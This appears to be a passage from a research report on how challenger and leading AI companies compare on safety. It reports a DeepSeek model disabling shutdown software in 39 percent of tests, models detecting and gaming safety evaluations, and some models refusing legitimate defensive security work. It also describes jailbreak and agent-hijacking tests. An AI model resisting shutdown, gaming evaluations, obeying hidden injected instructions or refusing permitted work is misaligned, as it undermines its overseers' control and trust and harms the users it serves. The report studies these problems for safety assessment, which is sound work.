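Being a challenger therefore predicts a low score better than being Chinese or having little money, but this doesn't show that it causes one. Perrigo's profile showed that Anthropic already stood out for its commitment to safety when it was the smallest frontier company, so its present position can't have made it careful in the first place. With only three leaders to compare, the traits of one or two firms can produce most of the pattern.

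### Mistral's last place under European law

Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, came last even though Europe has the most developed AI safety law. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reports that Mistral told the AFP news agency the index doesn't suit its way of developing models. The complaint is fair for a few indicators, such as the one that gives credit for stopping users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is impossible to prevent once the weights are public. But an open-weight developer can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers, and Mistral got an F in five of the six domains.

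European law also puts less pressure on Mistral than its European base suggests. The strictest duties apply to any company that sells the most advanced models in Europe, and *AI Act Documents*, a statement published with the EU's code of practice, gives models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its examples. Those three companies therefore face the same law as Mistral, and may face stricter duties if Mistral's models aren't advanced enough to count. The code also allows companies some privacy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies that sign the code have to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Mistral could in principle satisfy the regulator and still get an F from reviewers who can see only public documents.

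### How much of the gap is silence

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Among the challengers, the two that answered have an average score of 1.10, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't. Some of this gap comes from the scoring method, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered. The survey can also reveal policies that a company hasn't published, as it did with Meta's and Google DeepMind's arrangements for whistleblowers. xAI's score fell by half a point in the edition in which it stopped answering, so part of the fall may be due to missing information.

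But failure to respond can't explain the whole gap between leaders and challengers. Z.ai, which responded, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which didn't. Judging by the letter grades, leaving out the information-sharing domain would narrow the gap only from nearly 1.6 points to about 1.5.

The current harms domain, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and known incidents, depends least on a company's own account. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a C− there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failed xAI and Mistral. Much of the gap for the two Chinese companies could therefore be due to missing documentation, but that explanation works less well for xAI. Current harms grades are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a chatbot can do well on benchmarks for everyday harms and still help someone develop a pathogen.

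A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing still breaks the norm of publishing system cards, even if its models are safe. For catastrophic risk, though, it matters a great deal whether the company ran the tests, and the institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true.

The publisher isn't neutral. In the same report, the institute urges companies to restore their promises to pause and concludes that self-governance is no longer enough. One reviewer runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Grading every company harshly would lower all nine scores without changing the gap. The scores are more likely to be biased toward companies that talk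 about catastrophe as the institute does, such as Anthropic, and against those that play it down, such as Mistral.

University researchers ranked the companies in a different order in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and monitoring after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle, and xAI scored 14. So a company well behind the frontier can be far more open than the leaders. However, IBM has published no safety framework for severe risks, which makes it a poor example to follow on catastrophic risk.

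### How far safety frameworks have spread

Twenty companies have promised to publish a framework, sixteen of them at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, including all three leaders. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published other kinds of documents. None of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised to publish a framework.

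The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence for a race to the top than the index scores are. Only Anthropic had a framework in September 2023, and a little over two years later nine companies outside the leading group had one too. It isn't clear how many of them were following Anthropic's example, because they had also made a public promise at a summit. California's SB 53 now gives large developers a legal reason as well, so the fact that Meta and xAI still have frameworks is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it was in 2025.

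The frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR checked the twelve for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the same companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | METR's elements present (of 9) | SaferAI score |
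|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

These scores don't clearly separate the leaders from the rest. Meta and the Emirati company G42 both scored above Google DeepMind, though SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Wealth seems to help a company avoid the lowest scores but not reach high ones. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which are among the richest companies in the world, scored 16 to 18 percent, while the start-ups Magic and Cohere scored 11 and 8 percent.

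xAI's result shows which parts of a framework come cheaply. It matched Google DeepMind on identifying risks (22 percent each) and on analysing them (21 percent each). On treating risks, which means committing to particular safeguards and security measures, xAI scored 5 percent and Google DeepMind 27. Describing a danger costs a challenger very little, whereas a promised safeguard can delay a launch.

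A low score doesn't always mean neglect. Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because, it says, the research on them is "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". One can disagree with that judgment, but Cohere did consider these risks.

If companies reliably copied each other's best practice, the scores should be much higher. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best provision already published on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Even the leaders are well below 54 percent, though a provision that suits Anthropic may be expensive for Naver to adopt.

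These rankings depend on the method. AI Lab Watch, another audit, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, because it also counted things like safety research and system cards. Under SaferAI's criteria, a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its policy before it loosened its commitments in February 2026. The SaferAI scores and the AI Safety Index are also not fully independent, since the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although its own reviewers do the grading.

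### Signing and doing

Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, seven signed the Seoul commitments and five have published a framework. The three leaders and Mistral signed the whole EU code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese companies have taken no public position. These signatures are a poor guide to the index scores, since Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the code but came last, while Meta declined the code and scored highest among the challengers.

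The leaders differ more clearly from the other developers on a commitment that takes more work. The G7 countries invite developers to fill in a long questionnaire about their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. All three leaders have submitted theirs. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, have not, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A company can publish a framework without following it. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, but it relies partly on what the companies say about themselves. Outsiders can check some promises directly. For example, xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it then released Grok 4 without a system card. The institute's reviewers judged that two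 of the leaders, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also had records on whistleblowers that didn't match their policies.

The risk assessment grades come closest to measuring what companies have done, because the Future of Life Institute told reviewers to look at completed assessments and ignore stated commitments. Each leader got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the other four an F. Even the leaders' assessments were incomplete. No company had run a trial with human volunteers to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its test results.

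Legal penalties might bring practice closer to promises, but the current ones are small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and what counts as a violation is unclear. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, one fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fines also give companies a reason to make vague promises, since violations of precise ones are easier to prove.

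The newest promise is more specific about oversight. On 29 September 2026, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and the three leaders signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, it commits them to outside assessments of their safety practices and to an independent board committee that receives the results. That summer, the index's reviewers had found no advisory, audit or oversight body in xAI's framework. To comply, xAI will have to set up a committee and hire an assessor, and outsiders should be able to see whether it has.

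## Safety tests of challengers' and leaders' models

Outsiders can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack by asking it to, which is especially useful when its developer publishes little. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found safety results for only 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately.

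### What the tests measure

The simplest tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. For example, a tester might ask for help breaking into a hospital's computers and record whether the model declines. A higher refusal rate isn't always better, because some refused requests are legitimate. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates rank leading models wrongly on biological research prompts.

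Other tests use jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals and any filters around it. Testers make harmful requests using a jailbreak and count how often the model complies. These tests are a better guide to deliberate misuse, because a determined person won't give up after one refusal.

Hijacking tests apply to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sorting a user's email. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that an attacker can hide instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent may then send the user's private data to the attacker or run harmful software.

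If developers are careful because of their customers, challengers will probably improve at resisting hijacking before they improve at refusing to help with weapons, because a hijacked agent hurts the customer who uses it, while a jailbroken model usually hurts strangers.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, CAISI, which is part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In one hijacking test, DeepSeek's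 R1 tried to steal login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the American models, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

DeepSeek's models have since become much better at refusing direct requests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.3 percent of a set of harmful chemistry questions. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. The two tests used different questions, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown.

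Jailbreaks still worked almost every time. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports success rates of 98 to 100 percent in every domain. One of the three jailbreaks had already circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked without changes. A company that cared only about appearances might produce this pattern, because direct refusals are easier to notice than jailbreak resistance, but so might a company that tried to stop jailbreaks and lacked the skill or money.

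Fangcun AI, a Beijing-based safety group, tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model performed better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. But it disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests that warned it of an imminent shutdown, and in only 2 percent when Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown. These tests concern what the model does on its own initiative, so a better result doesn't mean that it is less willing to help a criminal.

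### GLM-5.2's mixed results

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The model's safety results varied sharply by type of test.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed, so it would often have been of little use to an attacker.

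GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking well. CAISI tried to make it carry out four malicious tasks through emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks in each case, and never succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test was much narrower, covering only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

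The results were worse when CAISI asked for technical work without an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of the software that runs web code in Chrome, along with the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

The harm from that willingness depends on how good the model is at building attacks. On the full set of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the possible steps towards a working attack, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had switched off the filters around the Anthropic and OpenAI models to measure their ability. The public gets those two models with the filters on, but can get GLM-5.2 without any.

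GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so some of the extra detail could be wrong and useless to someone trying to make a pathogen. Z.ai published no results of its own for safeguards or agent security.

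In the cyber tests, GLM-5.2's refusals seem to have depended largely on whether the request stated a bad purpose. Most real attackers could leave that purpose out, so the results on the 30 malicious requests are weak evidence that the model would stop a competent criminal.

### Does GLM-5.2 show challengers catching up on safety?

GLM-5.2 is better protected than the DeepSeek results of 2025 would have suggested. CAISI found then that a common jailbreak defeated DeepSeek's most secure model almost every time. Nine months later, GLM-5.2, also a Chinese model, resisted most malicious cyber requests under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. Its strong hijacking result is also what we would expect if customers push developers to fix the faults that hurt customers.

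But the two sets of results come from different companies and different tests, so they can't show whether Z.ai improved on its own earlier models. One company's success also doesn't mean that Chinese developers as a group are catching up, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed almost completely under jailbreaks a month before GLM-5.2 came out.

Z.ai's next model, GLM 5.3, also did nothing to limit dangerous cyber work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks, each with three separate stages: finding and explaining a security flaw, demonstrating it, and turning it into an attack. GLM 5.3 refused none of the 1,290 stages, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. The three models completed about 59 to 64 percent of the risky stages that Saebo and colleagues could check automatically.

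Five of the seven closed models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, refused every risky request. They also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones, which included requests to explain flaws and to give demonstrations of little use to an attacker. Because the five refused every demonstration, their refusals did not distinguish harmless ones from dangerous ones.

A model's refusals can hinder people who are defending against an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that leading companies' agents refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models. A challenger could therefore argue that its permissive model helps defenders whom the leaders' models turn away. That argument is reasonable for a model that explains a flaw, but weaker for one that builds a complete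 attack for anyone who asks.

GLM-5.2 is therefore evidence that Z.ai has partly caught up with the leaders. The company has come close to them on public hijacking attacks and openly malicious cyber requests, but not on biology or on building attacks, where mistakes could hurt many people who never used the model.

### Grok, Gemini, Meta and Mistral

Comparisons among American models also show large differences. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted American models for FAR.AI in July 2026. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

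| Model | Developer | Random jailbreaks that were universal | Expert jailbreaks that were universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 1.8% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0% | 0% |

xAI, the challenger, did worst, but Google, one of the leaders, was much closer to xAI than to Anthropic or OpenAI. The zero scores for Claude and GPT don't prove that they are secure, because a model that fails against up to about 0.4 percent of random jailbreaks could plausibly resist all 1,000 in a sample. FAR.AI also didn't test more sophisticated attacks.

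xAI had made progress in one important area. Ten of the expert jailbreaks had worked on biology requests with the previous model, Grok 4.3, and none did with Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor or easier. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist, but the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. A late entrant may not have had that year, though Google certainly had.

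*aiXamine* (2026) reports another set of jailbreak tests, which shows further differences within the groups. Higher scores are safer, and the last column gives the score on the type of attack that was hardest for most models to resist.

| Model | Developer | Open weights? | Overall score | Hardest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | Yes | 99 | 99 |
| Claude-4.5 | Anthropic | No | 98 | 96 |
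| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Yes | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 90 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | No | 78 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | No | 70 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | 52 | 11 |

Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, came first, but DeepSeek R1, which is also open-weight and Chinese, scored about as badly as two older closed American models, GPT-4o (51) and Grok 3 (47). So neither nationality nor open release determines how well a model resists prompts. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek, since R1 is much older than Qwen3.5. Grok's overall score rose to 78 with Grok 4.1, which suggests that a new entrant's safeguards can improve quickly.

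Scores can also fall from one version of a model to the next. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, scored Grok 4.3 at 70 and Grok 4.5 at 45, the lowest on its index at the time. Grok 4.7 scored 93 and ranked third in a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. But these rankings depend heavily on who does the testing. F5 Labs ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fourth from the top, while 0DIN, which also publishes security rankings, listed it as the riskiest model, with 36 percent of attacks succeeding.

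Google also did poorly in a public hijacking competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped analyze the data, found that attacks that beat the most secure models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

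The tests of Meta and Mistral used much older and smaller models. *LJ-Bench* (2026) compared eight open models on requests for help with crimes. Mistral-7B and an early DeepSeek model were among the easiest to jailbreak, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two most resistant. These results show that open-weight developers differed, but they are poor evidence about Meta's or Mistral's current safeguards.

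Some newcomers take part in outside testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a young American developer, includes hijacking tests by the security company Gray Swan. Reflection is also helping to pay for a public competition to find further weaknesses in its model and others.

### Filters around the model

Part of the gap between leaders and open-weight challengers comes from how testers run the models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, but tested the American models' safeguards through cloud services with their filters on. CAISI cautions that Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

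In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, the seven closed models produced 5,614 refusals, and 99.5 percent of these came from the provider's filters or an automatic switch to another model. This doesn't prove that the models would otherwise have helped, because a filter can block a request before the model can refuse it. Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals, for example, were immediate.

Other models had clearly begun the work. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) before a filter stopped it. In 12 stages, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working demonstration or attack in its workspace before the refusal. Without their filters, some leading models' results on cyber tasks would probably be closer to those of the open-weight models.

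CAISI's comparison is fair if we want to know the difference a criminal would face when choosing between a hosted Claude and a downloaded GLM-5.2. But to find out whether Z.ai trains its models as carefully as Anthropic does, testers would have to compare both without filters.

Missing filters can't explain every weak result. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have added filters, and the jailbreaks still worked almost every time. All four models in the July comparison were also hosted, so Grok's weakness there came from xAI's own safeguards, not from users running the model without them.

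### Testers with a stake in the result

CAISI's job includes promoting American AI as well as testing models. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST lists securing and advancing American leadership in AI among its aims. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A tester in this position might choose tests that Chinese models do badly on, or describe the results harshly.

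There are still reasons to trust the results. CAISI says it committed to a set of benchmarks for its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities before seeing any results. Its report on GLM-5.2 includes the tests of hijacking and malicious cyber requests on which the model did well. FAR.AI, which has been just as willing to report unflattering results about xAI and Google, also found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak.

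Chinese sources have their own interests. A Reuters report in The Straits Times described Fangcun's results as showing stronger safety controls with remaining gaps. Global Times wrote in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that DeepSeek's model was approaching or matching leading closed models in several areas. In the same article, Fangcun's chief executive said the problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. Fangcun says it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Its finding that the model often disabled shutdown software is hard to dismiss as national promotion.

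Models may also behave better when they detect a test. The research lab Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can detect when they are being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Fangcun also noticed this awareness in its DeepSeek tests. Better test detection could therefore explain some of the apparent progress in newer models, and the leaders' scores have the same problem.

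### Safeguards that users can remove

CAISI calls its safeguard results for open-weight models a lower bound, because they measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts, and users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals. This applies to good results too. The safeguards behind Qwen3.5's near-perfect jailbreak score and GLM-5.2's refusals may stop a casual user, but they are not a serious obstacle to someone who can modify the weights or who downloads a version that somebody else has modified.

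OpenAI used a more suitable test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model for dangerous biological and cyber work and measured what it could then do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version didn't reach the "High" level of capability in its safety framework. This result doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses harmful requests, so it is better evidence about misuse than any refusal rate.

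A test like this is harder for a challenger to run. OpenAI used its own advanced training tools, and a weaker attempt at retraining could make a dangerous model look harmless. Passing also gets harder as a challenger nears the frontier, because a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous once its refusals are gone. A developer whose altered model fails has to remove the dangerous ability itself or keep the weights private, because training the original to refuse more often won't fix the problem.

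## How individual challengers have behaved: xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Anthropic

Test results show how well a company's safeguards work, but not why the company built them. To help explain why challengers act as they do, the table compares what each company did with the pressure it was under at the time. It covers four current challengers and Anthropic, which started as one.

| Company | Entry | Main steps on safety | Pressure at the time |
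|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founded in 2021 | Held back its first chatbot in 2022; published a safety framework in 2023 | No law; founders and staff who cared about safety |
| xAI | Founded in 2023 | Published a framework and its first system card in August 2025 | Criticism from rivals' researchers; an overdue promise |
| Meta | First Llama model in 2023 | Published a framework in early 2025 and a fuller one later | A promise at the Seoul summit; later, American and European legal deadlines |
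| DeepSeek | Founded in 2023 | Has no framework | General Chinese AI rules; no promise to publish |
| Z.ai | Founded in 2019 | Has no framework, but answers outside surveys | General Chinese AI rules; an unkept promise at Seoul |

We can't estimate how often challengers defect from just five well-known companies. Some of them also faced several pressures at once, so it is hard to say which one worked. But a single case can disprove a general claim. Anthropic's early history, for example, shows that late entrants don't always neglect safety.

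### xAI's missing system card

xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that the company had promised at Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. The same month, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised.

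Safety researchers at two of the leaders publicly criticised xAI. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained that xAI had published nothing about dangerous-capability tests and that it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. He also objected to Grok's companion mode, which he thought would make users more emotionally dependent. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Barak had hesitated to post because he works for a competitor.

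Both men work for companies that gain if customers distrust Grok. But Marks admitted that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own safety reporting, and said they at least tested their models and wrote down what they found. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability tests. He gave no results, and xAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed.

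On 20 August, about five weeks after the criticism, xAI published a safety framework and a system card for Grok 4. The timing suggests the criticism helped, but the company had other reasons to act. It was about three months past a deadline it had set itself in a draft framework, and California was about to pass SB 53.

Two innocent explanations for the missing card, a lack of money and disbelief in the danger, don't fit xAI well. The company had plenty of money, and its founder has called AI an existential threat since 2014.

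### One test for loss of control

The framework that xAI (2025) published in August said the company could deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

The first condition came with fairly specific safeguards. With help from groups such as SecureBio and RAND, xAI identified the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around supply controls and carrying out certain laboratory procedures. It planned to use filters to block conversations about those steps. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on the model's ordinary refusals, because Grok had proved less capable than a human professional in outside tests.

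The MASK condition was the only numerical limit for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. In MASK, a model answers the same question twice, first when asked neutrally and then under pressure to lie. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The second answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the first.

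This is weak evidence about loss of control, where the worry is that a model will pursue its own aims. A model that says there are mammoths is responding to pressure from its instructions. A model with its own aims might answer honestly to gain trust. It might also recognise the test, and xAI acknowledges in its framework that models may behave differently when they do.

The 50 percent limit was also very loose. Refusals and evasions don't count as lies, so a model could lie 49 percent of the time, evade the rest of the questions and still pass. xAI defended the limit by arguing that loss-of-control scenarios are speculative and hard to specify, and that many require abilities such as hacking, which it already tracked. That last point is a reason to measure hacking ability carefully, but it doesn't make 50 percent a sensible limit for dishonesty.

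xAI soon broke even this rule. About a week after publishing the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose own system card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. The card played down the result because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and xAI didn't expect people to use it as a general assistant. The framework contained no such exception. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the violation after California's governor signed SB 53, which makes such violations punishable.

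### Did the criticism change more than paperwork?

Marks and Barak had complained mainly about missing documents, and xAI improved its documentation first. It published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, before California's requirements applied. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) added an assessment of harmful manipulation, a risk the August framework hadn't covered.

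There is also some evidence that xAI's safeguards have improved. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but only on biology requests. xAI's 2025 framework was most specific about biology, so it may have led to the improvement. But a year had passed since the criticism, so other pressures could explain it.

Other parts of the company's conduct changed little or got worse. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age verification and failing content moderation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI that summer. They also found no procedure linking a failed test to a release decision, the gap that Grok Code Fast 1 had exposed.

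The criticism therefore probably sped up xAI's disclosure and may have contributed to its biology safeguards, but it didn't make the company treat its own limits as binding.

### Grok since the merger with SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and completed SpaceX's public share offering in June, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. xAI now also uses the name SpaceXAI. In Shavell's model of liability, a parent company makes a subsidiary more careful if the parent has something to lose. SpaceX at least had to tell investors about the danger, and its filing disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*.

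xAI has revised its framework twice since August 2025. The version that xAI (2025) published in December was meant to comply with California's law, and the one that xAI (2026) published in June borrows its terms from the EU's code of practice. In some ways the June version is stronger. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says that it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. It also lists state-sponsored hackers among the threats it must plan for, whereas the first version claimed protection only against non-state thieves.

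But the June framework's rules on assessing and accepting risk contain no numerical limits. The final decision rests on an overall judgment of the evidence. An outsider could see that xAI had broken its policy by comparing 71.9 percent with 50 percent, but can't check an overall judgment that way.

Grok 4.5, the first big release after the share offering, repeated the problem with Grok 4. It launched on 8 July 2026, and Park noted that it had no system card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. That six-day delay is much better than the roughly six weeks Grok 4's card took, but customers were already using the model by then.

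The card also reads partly as an advertisement. SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is to describe what the model can do, and promises "non-intrusive safeguards" and no restrictions on legitimate uses. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised xAI for having no data on how well its models can help to build new versions of themselves, an ability the reviewers regard as potentially dangerous. SpaceXAI now reports some data on this for Grok 4.5, but treats a high score as a strength rather than a risk.

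SpaceXAI's safety figures are hard to reconcile with outside tests. The company reports that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73 percent of prohibited requests under jailbreak attacks. FAR.AI tested the same model that month and found that most of its own expert jailbreaks worked reliably in at least one domain. The two tests used different attacks and counted success differently. Still, an average over many attacks can hide the few that work reliably, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

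The MASK result fell to 0.67 percent, but SpaceXAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change answers one objection to the test and also means the new figure can't be compared with the old limit. SpaceXAI now calls the result a release indicator rather than a pass-or-fail condition.

The next release went more smoothly. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 launched in Europe according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). SpaceXAI gave unnamed outside evaluators a version without safeguards and says they confirmed its own findings on hacking ability. It also says the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the framework's thresholds, but it doesn't give those thresholds next to the scores.

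The safeguard results were mixed, even by the company's own measurements. Under its standard jailbreaks, compliance with harmful requests fell from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 percent for Grok 4.6, but on StrongREJECT, a public test, it rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. On SpaceXAI's private hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 35.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This nearly reverses FAR.AI's ranking of Grok 4.5 and Sol, and outsiders can't check SpaceXAI's questions. F5 Labs' high score for Grok 4.7 suggests further progress, but its scores for Grok have swung widely between versions.

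Musk marketed Grok 4.5 as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is a fast follower's pitch, and customers persuaded by it have little reason to wait for a safety report.

### Meta's better grade and its delayed models

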